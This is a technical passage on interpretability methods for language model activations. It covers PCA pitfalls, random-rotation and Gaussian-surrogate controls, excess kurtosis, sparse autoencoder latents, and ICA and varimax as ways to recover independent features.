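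Studies that use different tokens can therefore reach very different conclusions about the same kind of model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with large middle-layer activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, only one or two components explain 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while Llama-3-8B needs hundreds at every depth. Almost all of the 97% for Llama-3.1-8B in the table came from the first position, so the two results need not conflict.

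### What centring and normalization change

PCA normally starts by subtracting the mean activation vector. If a researcher skips this step, the leading direction may simply point along the mean. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, found this in the inputs to the layer-27 MLP of Qwen3-0.6B, where the mean and the leading direction had a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99 (1 means parallel). Almost every token's activation vector pointed partly along the mean, so the leading direction reflects an offset the tokens share. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports a shared offset at every layer of the residual stream in four sizes of GPT-2.

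Centring removes this offset but barely reduces the effect of tokens with huge norms. In the example above, it lowers the average squared reading along $\mathbf{u}$ only from 100 to 99.

Row normalization reduces the influence of those tokens by rescaling every activation vector to length one before PCA. In the example, the share of variance along $\mathbf{u}$ falls from 99% to about 1%. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) offers this rescaling as an option in its plotting tool, because a few outliers can hide the structure among the other tokens. Row normalization also helps ICA converge. On a million activation vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, Liu and Han's ICA algorithm met its strict convergence test in 8 of 12 layers with row normalization and in 2 of 12 without it. However, the rescaling discards any information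 in the length of the vector.

Variance can remain concentrated even after normalization. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) reports that, in six models, 30 components explain 40–90% of the variance of normalized residual vectors with thousands of dimensions. However, the study pooled all layers and used only prompts that teach a task by example, so its figures may be higher than for one layer on general text.

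### Outlier channels, position, frequency and topic

Some coordinates of the residual stream, often called outlier channels, have an unusually large scale. The post by Elhage and colleagues in the Transformer Circuits Thread mentions values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. If one of 768 uncorrelated coordinates had a standard deviation 20 times that of the rest, it would account for 400/(400 + 767), or 34%, of the variance, and the first principal component would be that coordinate.

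*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) studies outlier channels in the last layer. These are coordinates that take extreme values on most inputs, unlike massive activations, which occur on only a few tokens. The paper concludes that these channels push the model towards predicting frequent words, and that the other coordinates counteract them when other words fit the context better. This finding about single coordinates may not apply to principal components. Centred PCA subtracts the mean, so a coordinate that is extreme on nearly every token affects the components only to the extent that it varies.

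To separate position from the content of the text, *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) splits the activation vector at position $t$ of text $c$ into four parts:

$$\mathbf{h}_{c,t} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + \mathbf{pos}_t + \mathbf{ctx}_c + \mathbf{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the overall mean, $\mathbf{pos}_t$ is the average deviation from it at position $t$ across texts, and $\mathbf{ctx}_c$ is the average deviation within text $c$. The last term is the remainder. Centring removes only $\boldsymbol{\mu}$, so principal components can still reflect position or anything that stays constant through a text, such as its topic or language.

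Position can take up very few dimensions. Some models, including GPT-2, add a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Ning and colleagues report that GPT-2's position vectors form a helix. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that ten components hold 99.8% of the variance of the position vectors in a 768-dimensional model. This figure doesn't measure how much of a layer's total variance comes from position.

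The same study found that the model also writes position into other directions. In each of the five attention heads it examined (heads are the parallel parts of an attention layer), only 0.2% to 18.8% of the variance in what the head wrote about position lay within those ten principal components. Removing these other directions from the heads' outputs raised the model's prediction error by 0.0117 nats, a small increase but 38 times larger than the one from control removals. The leading components of the position vectors therefore miss position information that the model uses.

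Evidence on whether principal components capture topic or language is mostly indirect. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B to match foreign-language terms with their English counterparts. The score was the average of 1/rank for the correct term. Removing the mean and the first principal component raised the score for Chinese from 0.65 to 0.76, with similar gains for Russian and Arabic, but made almost no difference for program code. The removed part seems to have been irrelevant to the terms' meaning, and might have been language or just an offset common to all the terms.

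### Dense latents near the leading components

SAEs can be used to check whether the leading components are real features of a model. Most SAE latents are active on few tokens, but dense latents are active on more than 10% of them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training creates dense latents. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the dense latents seem to reflect something in the activations themselves.

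Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. One such pair reconstructs most of the first principal component, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. The pair persisted when Sun and colleagues changed the dictionary's size and sparsity, but they could not readily interpret it. The other dense latents had little overlap with the top five components.

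Some of those other latents track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text, and some in the last layers promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They also warn that dense latents may span the right subspace without aligning with the directions the model uses. PCA has the same ambiguity when variances are equal.

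Delisle and Tan found that the latents near the first component can be much less stable. They trained several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, keeping the 64 most active latents for each token. Each SAE reconstructed the first component from dozens of latents only partly aligned with it, and at most 2.6% of these had a match in another run. In five of the ten models, the SAEs also had one or two latents closely aligned with the component, and those recurred in every run.

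The choice of sparsity rule seems to cause much of this instability. A limit on the number of active latents allows many equally good ways to reconstruct one strong direction. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total activity in GPT-2, the share of the 50 most important latents with a match in another run rose from 6% to 95%.

A dominant component can also make an SAE look better than it is. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

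These results suggest that the first component is often part of the model's computation, since later layers rely on massive activations. But the latents that reconstruct it may be artefacts of a single training run, and none of this evidence shows that the component represents a concept.

### PCA on contrast pairs

PCA does much better on contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs that match except for one concept, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question. Zou and colleagues popularized this approach in 2023 under the name representation engineering. They subtracted one activation vector from the other in each pair and used the first principal component of the differences as the concept's direction.

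Written in terms of features, the difference within a pair is

$$\mathbf{x}^+-\mathbf{x}^- = (a_k^+-a_k^-)\,\mathbf{d}_k+\sum_{i\neq k}(a_i^+-a_i^-)\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where feature $k$ is the concept of interest. If the inputs are well matched, the terms in the sum are close to zero and the difference lies almost entirely along $\mathbf{d}_k$. One precaution is necessary. If we always subtract in the same order, all the differences point the same way, and centring removes the concept along with the mean. Subtracting in a random order avoids this.

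The choice of data gives the concept far more variance than it has in ordinary text, where it may be rare. PCA can then recover the concept because it dominates the variance. Although PCA uses no labels, someone had to know the concept to build the pairs, so this isn't unsupervised discovery.

The first component can also mix the concept with anything else that differs consistently within the pairs. Suppose the honest answers are also more formal, and formality changes half as much as honesty, in an orthogonal direction. The first component then lies 27 degrees from the honesty direction and responds to both.

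Recent work on personas shows how much principal components depend on the data. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) averages a model's activations for each of several hundred roles the model plays, then applies PCA to these averages. In three models, between 4 and 19 components explain 70% of the variance between roles. On ordinary chat responses, the persona components explain only 19–34% of the variance in activations.

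PCA on designed data can still be informative, because choosing which factors vary does not determine which one dominates the activations, or at which layers. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) inserted each of 100 concepts into a model's activations at each of ten positions in a prompt. It averaged the final token's activation vector over 30 repetitions, which suppressed other variation, and ran PCA on the averages. Position dominated only from a certain layer onwards (layer 17 in LLaMA-3.1-8B-IT), where the points formed ten clusters, one for each position.

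### Information about a concept and response to it alone

A component can carry information about a concept without being monosemantic. In the earlier example with two neurons and two overlapping features, both principal components, $c_1$ and $c_2$, respond to both features. Yet $0.559c_1+1.118c_2$ recovers the strength of feature 1 exactly.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on sequences from hidden Markov models, which produce symbols according to a hidden state that changes at random. It used linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of coordinates, to recover the best possible estimate of the hidden state. It concludes that the leading principal components summarize this estimate faithfully. But an ordinary linear probe can combine its inputs in any proportion, so it would do equally well after any rotation of the same components. The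 probes' success is therefore evidence about the subspace the components span, and doesn't show that any one component responds only to the hidden state.

A single direction can carry different information in different texts. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found two dense latents with opposite directions that distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. They pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other and asked a second language model which latent's examples the new output resembled. The answer was unclear in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts.

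## What does a random rotation control for?

A random rotation is a baseline for the choice of axes. If neurons are easier to interpret than randomly rotated axes, then the neuron basis is special in some way. But a rotation doesn't change how the activation vectors are arranged relative to each other, so it can't show whether they contain sparse features. Testing for sparse features requires a comparison with artificial data that lack them.

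### Three controls

The simplest control, which we call a raw rotation, replaces the neurons with the coordinates of $\mathbf{y} = Q\mathbf{x}$, where $Q$ is a random rotation. It tests whether neurons are better units than arbitrary perpendicular directions.

A whitened rotation computes $\mathbf{y} = Q\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is the whitened activation vector. Because $Q$ cancels out of the covariance, the coordinates of $\mathbf{y}$ have the same second moments as whitened principal components or the outputs of ICA. If ICA's units are easier to interpret than these coordinates, the reason must be the particular rotation that ICA finds.

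A Gaussian surrogate replaces the data instead of the axes. It consists of artificial activation vectors

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}} = \boldsymbol{\mu} + V\Lambda^{1/2}\mathbf{g},$$

where the entries of $\mathbf{g}$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The surrogate has the mean and covariance of the real activations and no other structure. If a method does just as well on the surrogate, its result is no evidence of anything beyond covariance.

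| Control | What stays the same | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rotation | lengths, distances and angles | the directions we read | Are neurons special? |
| Whitened rotation | second moments of the coordinates | the rotation after whitening | Is this rotation special? |
| Gaussian surrogate | mean and covariance | everything else about the data | Is there structure beyond covariance? |

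ICA whitens the activations as well as rotating them, so comparing it with a random rotation of the raw activations changes two things at once. Whitening can make a large difference. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component holds 96.7% of the variance in layer 6 of GPT-2. A typical random direction in that layer would get more than 90% of its variance from that component, so most units from a raw rotation would respond to the same few tokens. ICA could easily look better than those units even if its choice of rotation were no better than chance.

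### Excess kurtosis and the effect of mixing

Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For a reading $y$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(y-m)^4\big]}{\sigma^4}-3.$$

The fourth power gives most of the weight to extreme readings, and subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a normal distribution. Sparse features have high excess kurtosis because they are usually off and occasionally far from their mean. If a feature is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always at the same strength, the formula becomes

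$$\kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)}-6.$$

A feature that is active 1% of the time therefore has an excess kurtosis of 1/0.0099 − 6, or about 95.

Now suppose that we read a mixture of $n$ independent features, $y = w_1a_1+\dots+w_na_n$. To keep the algebra short, rescale each feature to mean zero and variance one, and let the squared weights add up to 1. When we expand the fourth power, every term that contains a feature to an odd power averages to zero, which leaves

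$$\mathbb{E}[y^4] = \sum_i w_i^4\,\mathbb{E}[a_i^4]+3\sum_{i\neq j}w_i^2w_j^2.$$

The second sum equals $1-\sum_i w_i^4$, and $\mathbb{E}[a_i^4]$ is $\kappa_i+3$. Substituting both and subtracting 3 gives

$$\kappa_y = \sum_i w_i^4\kappa_i.$$

For a random direction in $n$ dimensions, $\sum_i w_i^4$ averages $3/(n+2)$, or about $3/n$ when $n$ is large. A random mixture of 512 features that are each active 1% of the time therefore has an excess kurtosis of about 95 × 3/512, or 0.56. Exactly equal weights would give 0.19. Both values are small because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions is close to normal even when each one is far from normal.

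Such a mixture is only approximately Gaussian. In a million independent samples from a normal distribution, the measured excess kurtosis would typically be within about 0.005 of zero, so a value of 0.56 would be easy to detect. But a histogram would hardly show the difference, and it wouldn't show that the layer contained features with a kurtosis of 95.

The earlier example with two neurons and two features shows how the controls differ. Each feature is active on 10% of tokens and has an excess kurtosis of 5.1. After whitening, the rotation that isolates the features gives 5.1 on both axes, while a random rotation gives 3.8 on average. PCA whitening gives 2.6, because its axes mix the two features equally. The Gaussian surrogate gives zero. Comparing PCA whitening only with the surrogate would correctly show that the data have structure beyond covariance, but not that PCA's rotation is the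 worst possible one for finding it.

Heavy tails don't always come from sparse features. Suppose that whitened activation vectors follow a normal distribution, except that on a random half of the tokens they are twice as long. Every direction then has an excess kurtosis of 1.08. The data differ from their surrogate, but no rotation is better than any other and there are no sparse features. A whitened rotation would reveal this by scoring as well as ICA.

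### Why a rotation cannot test for sparse structure

Rotating the activations rotates the best dictionary for them in the same way, so you can't test an SAE by training another on randomly rotated activations and checking whether it does worse.

Take an SAE with encoder weights $W_e$, decoder weights $W_d$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$. For the rotated activations $Q\mathbf{x}$, use $W_eQ^{\top}$, $QW_d$ and $Q\mathbf{b}_d$, and keep $\mathbf{b}_e$. The latents are then

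$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_eQ^{\top}(Q\mathbf{x}-Q\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)=\mathbf{f},$$

exactly as before. The new reconstruction is $Q\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, and because a rotation preserves lengths,

$$\lVert Q\mathbf{x}-Q\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1=\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1.$$

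The loss is the same on every token. The argument also works in reverse, so no dictionary for the rotated data can beat the best one for the original data. Each latent has the same activation on every token, so any label would fit it equally well. In practice, two training runs could still differ a little because Adam is sensitive to rotation, but that difference wouldn't be evidence about sparsity in the data.

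A Gaussian surrogate does remove the sparse features, so it can also serve as a null model when researchers test features by compression.

An SAE fails on rotated activations if the SAE isn't rotated too. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found this by comparing models that differed only in their random training seed. Some were transformers with about 104,000 parameters that processed sequences of brackets, and the others were nine copies of Pythia-70m. An SAE trained on one model's residual stream usually reconstructed another's worse than predicting the mean activation vector would. McCann then used one batch of activations to find the rotation that best aligned the two models. After this rotation, the share of variance the same SAE explained was within 0.025 of its share on its own model at every internal site of the bracket models. In Pythia-70m, it explained 85–99% of the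 variance.

This is what the equations predict if the two models are roughly rotated copies of each other. But the recovery is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks, because aligning the covariance alone could account for most of it. In the bracket models, the SAE also explained 94–98% of the variance of Gaussian surrogates. Comparing when individual latents are active is a stricter test. After the rotation, the average correlation between a latent's activity in two bracket models was 0.27 to 0.74, depending on the site. In Pythia-70m, it was 0.25 to 0.44. The models therefore seem to share some sparse structure, but they are not exact rotated copies.

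One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a simple rotation. McCann compared the decoder directions of SAEs trained on different Pythia seeds, without aligning them first. In the intermediate layers, the best matches had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. McCann suggests that the decoder directions match across seeds and only the encoders are rotated. But rotating the data should rotate both, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would leave hardly any similarity. The SAEs could match because they started from the same initial weights and stayed close to them, but this is only a guess.

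### Are neurons easier to interpret than random directions?

The first well-known comparison of single units with random directions found no difference in how interpretable they looked. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, collected the images with the highest activations on single units of image classifiers and along random directions. For handwritten digits, the images for one random direction had a loop at the lower left, and those for another had a round stroke at the top. These sets looked as coherent as the sets for single units, and the same was true of AlexNet, a classifier of photographs. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neuron basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer.

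Four years later, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, reached the opposite conclusion with a different measure. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit they marked the regions where its activity was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the regions that showed each concept:

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{\text{area where the unit is active and the concept is present}}{\text{area where either is true}}.$$

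Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its intersection over union (IoU) with some concept was above 0.04, and scored a layer by the number of different concepts its units detected. The threshold is lenient, since an overlap of about 8% is enough when the unit's active region and the concept's region are the same size. A detector isn't necessarily monosemantic, because a unit could pass the threshold for several concepts and they kept only the best match.

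They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. With partial rotations, the number fell steadily as the rotation grew. If most directions were as interpretable as the neurons, the number should have stayed about the same, so this layer's neurons seem to be more interpretable than most directions.

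The extended study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), repeated the rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and the other on objects. The score fell in both. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers of a scene classifier on rotated activations. The classifier reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. Evidently, a network can classify scenes almost as accurately with axes that people find much harder to interpret.

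They also found a likely reason for the disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues. For some concepts, such as heads, the top images for a rotated unit looked very consistent, yet its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single neuron. Szegedy and colleagues had looked only at the top images, where a random direction looks most interpretable.

The same weakness turned up in language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took the ten sentences with the highest readings on a neuron or a random direction in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set and, as a further control, in sets of ten random sentences, without knowing which sets were random.

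| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns in the top sentences were therefore real, but they were no more common for neurons than for random directions. With so few sets, the study could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

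The patterns also changed with the source of the text. For one neuron, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections of text.

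Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this mainly to the geometry of the activations. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to be near one another and to have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster furthest out in a given direction differs between datasets. A shared theme among the top examples may therefore reflect the dataset more than the unit.

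The BERT and AlexNet results are compatible because the two studies tested different kinds of axes. Each AlexNet unit passes through its own ReLU, which makes the unit axes privileged, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues used coordinates of BERT's residual stream. Random directions could match the coordinates in the residual stream and still do much worse than neurons inside an MLP.

Later studies of MLP neurons support this distinction. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) compares trained neurons with versions whose weights have the same size but point in random directions. Across three experiments and four architectures, at most 0.000025% of the randomized neurons, on average, reached the study's main threshold for specialization, far below the share of trained neurons. Unlike a raw rotation, which mixes the existing activations, this control gives each neuron new weights. It is also an easy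 baseline to beat, because random weights in a high-dimensional space almost never line up with any particular direction.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units in Llama 3.1 8B that account for its choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates of the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together as it writes to the residual stream. They suggest that this is because the neuron axes are privileged and the output axes are not. A raw rotation could test this explanation. If it is right, rotating the neuron activations should make the sets much larger, while rotating the output should make little difference.

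### Do SAE directions line up with neurons?

A raw rotation can't change how sparse the best dictionary is, but it changes how the dictionary's directions relate to the neuron axes. If the directions have no special relation to the neurons, rotating them shouldn't change their typical pattern of weights.

*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* applies this idea to an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. It calculates the excess kurtosis of the 2,048 weights in each latent's decoder direction. Unlike the kurtosis above, this one averages over neurons instead of tokens. It is high for a direction that uses a few neurons strongly, whereas a random rotation spreads the weights out until they look normally distributed and the excess kurtosis is near zero.

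Almost all the latents scored higher than a random normal baseline, excluding a large group that were hardly ever active. The highest scores were around 1,700, close to the maximum of about 2,043 for a direction that uses a single neuron. The neuron basis is therefore privileged for this dictionary, but most latents don't correspond to single neurons. About 4% of the latents were dominated by one neuron, another 4% had most of their weight on a handful, and the remaining 92% spread their weights over many. The true features could be more concentrated, because noise in SAE training may have added many small weights.

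### Why random directions should match the covariance

Random directions also serve as a baseline in experiments that change a model's activations and measure the effect on its output. How the experimenter draws them matters a great deal. An isotropic direction is equally likely to point anywhere, while a covariance-matched direction comes from a Gaussian surrogate and so tends to point where real activations vary most.

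In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) compared isotropic and covariance-matched directions in GPT-2 Small. He fed the model sequences of ten tokens, moved the last token's activation vector along each kind of direction at an early point in the residual stream, and measured how far the predicted probabilities for the next token shifted. Isotropic directions had much less effect, so he rejected them as a baseline.

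A likely reason is that real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose 10 of the model's 768 dimensions hold half the variance. An isotropic step puts about 1.3% of its squared length into those 10 dimensions, while a covariance-matched step puts about half there. If the model responds mainly to directions in which its activations normally vary, the isotropic step will have little effect. An experimenter who compared SAE directions with isotropic ones could then mistake an effect of covariance for evidence of real features.

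Heimersheim used the matched baseline to look for structure beyond covariance. He moved one real activation vector towards another, on the theory that the two differ in relatively few features. The output began to change sooner than it did along covariance-matched random directions, which seemed to support the idea that the model is especially sensitive to feature directions.

He later became less confident in this result. In a September 2024 note, he wrote that baseline effects he had since found with a colleague, Lee, might explain much of the difference. Matching the mean and covariance had removed one large confound, but other properties of real activations could still have made the random directions a poor comparison.

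The note doesn't apply to Heimersheim's other main experiment, which varied the starting point instead of the direction. When he started from a real activation vector, random changes barely affected the output until they had turned the vector by about 40 degrees. When he started from a surrogate vector, drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output changed immediately. Covariance alone can't explain that difference. Sparse features might, but he pointed out that GPT-2 might also just behave strangely when it receives activations unlike any it normally produces.

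## Can any rotation isolate concepts?

A rotation can isolate every feature in a layer if the features are independent, at most one of them is normally distributed, and the layer has at least as many dimensions as features. The activations usually have to be whitened first. ICA searches for this rotation, and people can label most of the units it finds in language models. But a language model's concepts are probably too numerous and too correlated for any rotation to isolate them all.

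### Reading directions and writing directions

In the example with two neurons and two features, the layer adds the writing direction $\mathbf{d}_1 = (1, 0)$ to the activation vector when feature 1 is active and the writing direction $\mathbf{d}_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ when feature 2 is active. To read feature 1 without interference, we need a vector whose dot product is 1 with $\mathbf{d}_1$ and 0 with $\mathbf{d}_2$. That vector is $\mathbf{r}_1 = (1, -0.75)$, since 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0. For feature 2 it is $\mathbf{r}_2 = (0, 1.25)$. In general, if the writing directions are the columns of an invertible matrix $A$, the vectors that read each feature without interference are the rows of $A^{-1}$.

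No rotation of the neuron axes can separate the two features, because their reading vectors are about 127 degrees apart and rotated axes stay at right angles. An axis that responds only to feature 1 must be perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_2$, and one that responds only to feature 2 must be perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}_1$. Those two axes are at right angles only if $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ are. The neuron basis isolates only feature 2, because the second neuron lies along $\mathbf{r}_2$ but the first neuron's activation is feature 1 plus 0.6 times feature 2.

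Whitening removes the obstacle by making the feature directions perpendicular, after which a turn of 45 degrees lines them up with the axes. The combined map is

$$W = \frac{1}{0.3}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\\ 0 & 1.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its rows are the clean reading vectors, each divided by its feature's standard deviation of 0.3. Only the last step is a rotation, so the rows don't have to be perpendicular.

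Confusing the two kinds of direction leads to errors in experiments. If we added $\mathbf{r}_1$ to an activation vector to strengthen feature 1, we would raise feature 1 by 1.56 but lower feature 2 by 0.94. In ICA Lens, Liu and Han therefore use the reading map to score components and collect examples, and its inverse (or pseudoinverse, when there are fewer components than dimensions) to change activations.

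### How ICA finds the rotation

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presented ICA as an extension of PCA, which can make coordinates independent only up to second moments. ICA subtracts the mean, whitens the data, and then searches for the rotation whose coordinates are least Gaussian.

The third step works because mixing features makes a reading more Gaussian. Suppose that after whitening we apply a rotation, and that coordinate $j$ of the result contains feature $i$ with weight $q_{ji}$. The formula for the excess kurtosis of a mixture then gives, for all the coordinates together,

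$$\sum_j \kappa(y_j) = \sum_i \kappa_i \sum_j q_{ji}^4.$$

The squared weights of each feature add up to 1, so the sum of their fourth powers is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the feature appears in a single coordinate. If every feature has positive excess kurtosis, the total excess kurtosis of the coordinates is therefore largest when each coordinate contains exactly one feature.

In the example, if the axes are at an angle $\theta$ from the correct ones, each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of $5.1(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$. PCA whitening leaves the axes 45 degrees off, where the excess kurtosis is 2.6. It rises to 3.2 at 30 degrees and 4.5 at 15 degrees, and reaches its maximum of 5.1 when the axes are correct. An algorithm can therefore find the correct axes by rotating them in the direction that increases the kurtosis.

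Kurtosis is sensitive to a few extreme readings because it uses the fourth power. FastICA, the algorithm Liu and Han use, can instead measure non-Gaussianity with the average of $\log\cosh y$, which grows only in proportion to $y$ when $y$ is large. This limits the influence of any single token.

### When the answer is unique

Comon also proved when ICA has a unique solution. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) states the theorem for data of the form $\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{s}$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and the entries of $\mathbf{s}$ are independent, non-constant sources. The data determine $A$, up to the order and scale of its columns, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian.

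The proof uses an older result, the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, any variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. So if ICA's outputs are independent, a non-Gaussian feature can appear in only one of them. If only one feature is Gaussian, it can't appear in two outputs either, because they would then be correlated. But two Gaussian features can both appear in the same two outputs without making the outputs dependent, so the data don't determine the rotation between those features. Wang and Seigal cite a further theorem under which the non-Gaussian features' writing directions remain unique however many Gaussian features there are.

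Most concepts should easily meet the non-Gaussian condition, since a feature that is usually off is far from normally distributed. Independence is harder to meet. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle point out in *An introduction to independent component analysis* that assuming independence, rather than only a lack of correlation, removes PCA's freedom to rotate.

### Varimax and heavy tails

Psychologists met the same problem decades before ICA. Factor analysis summarizes test scores by a few underlying factors, such as verbal and mathematical ability, and any rotation of the factors fits the scores equally well. In the 1930s and 1940s, Louis Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that sets the most weights between factors and test scores to zero. Henry Kaiser introduced varimax in 1958, and it became the most popular way to compute a rotation. Many statisticians objected that the choice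 of rotation was arbitrary, because under a model with Gaussian factors no rotation fits better than another.

Rohe and Zeng (2020) answer in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* that the objection fails when the factors aren't Gaussian. Their version of varimax rescales the principal components to equal variance, then chooses the rotation that maximizes the sum of the fourth powers of the readings. This amounts to ICA with kurtosis as the measure of non-Gaussianity. They prove that, with unlimited data, varimax recovers every factor up to order and sign if the factors are independent and all have positive excess kurtosis.

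Rohe and Zeng show that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time is sparse enough to guarantee positive excess kurtosis, whatever its other values. The limit is slightly looser for a feature that is either off or active at one fixed strength. By the earlier formula, such a feature has positive excess kurtosis if it is active on less than 21% of tokens.

This condition is stricter than Comon's. A feature that is active half the time has an excess kurtosis of −2, and an equal mixture of two such features has −1. Varimax maximizes kurtosis, so it would select the mixture and return the worst possible rotation. ICA can avoid this by maximizing departures from normality in either direction.

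Weakly non-Gaussian factors also take more data to recover. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a sufficient sample size for varimax. As the factors approach normality, this size grows with the inverse square of the excess kurtosis, so halving the excess kurtosis quadruples it. It is unknown whether a smaller sample would be enough.

Rohe and Zeng tried the method on 300,000 New York Times articles, recording which of 102,660 words each article contained. When they plotted one principal component against another, many articles lay in streaks running from the origin at an angle to the axes. Varimax rotated the axes to follow the streaks. Before the rotation, they had removed 12 of the 50 leading components because a few unusual articles dominated them, much as tokens with huge norms dominate the first component in language models.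 Thurstone had used such streaks as a diagnostic, warning that no placement of the axes is convincing when points spread evenly inside a circle.

### ICA on three language models

Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million residual-stream activation vectors from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They also fitted it to the models' token embeddings, which represent each token without its context.

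Standard FastICA often fails on such data because it accepts a result only when every component has stopped changing between iterations. A few oscillating components can make it reject a whole layer. Even with the row normalization described earlier, four GPT-2 layers failed this test. Liu and Han added a fallback that accepts a layer when 95% of its components have settled and flags the rest as unstable, and two of the four layers then passed. If a layer still fails, their program halves the number of components and tries again, so some layers end up with fewer components than dimensions.

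They then compared the excess kurtosis of readings along three sets of directions. The readings were close to Gaussian along random directions, had heavier tails along the decoder directions of public SAEs, and had the heaviest tails along ICA's directions. The order was the same in all three models.

ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its first place mainly confirms that the search worked. It can find some excess kurtosis even in normal data. In a Gaussian surrogate with 768 dimensions and a million samples, each whitened vector has a length of about $\sqrt{768}$, so an axis drawn through one of them would have an excess kurtosis of about $768^2/10^6$, or 0.6, from that sample alone. This effect can't explain the GPT-2 results, because 49 of the 50 components that Liu and Han later sampled for labelling had an excess kurtosis of at least 3. At Gemma's full width of 2,304 dimensions,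 the same calculation gives 5.3, so fitting ICA to a Gaussian surrogate would be a useful check there.

The other two positions are harder to interpret. Liu and Han drew the random directions without whitening, so the gap between random directions and ICA reflects both whitening and the choice of rotation. For the SAEs, they read the activations along writing directions. In the two-feature example, reading along $\mathbf{d}_1$ instead of $\mathbf{r}_1$ lowers the excess kurtosis from 5.1 to 3.1, because some of feature 2 leaks in. The latents' own activations, which come from the encoder, could have much heavier tails than this comparison suggests. The SAEs' middle position does show that SAE training favours non-Gaussian directions, even though kurtosis is not its objective.

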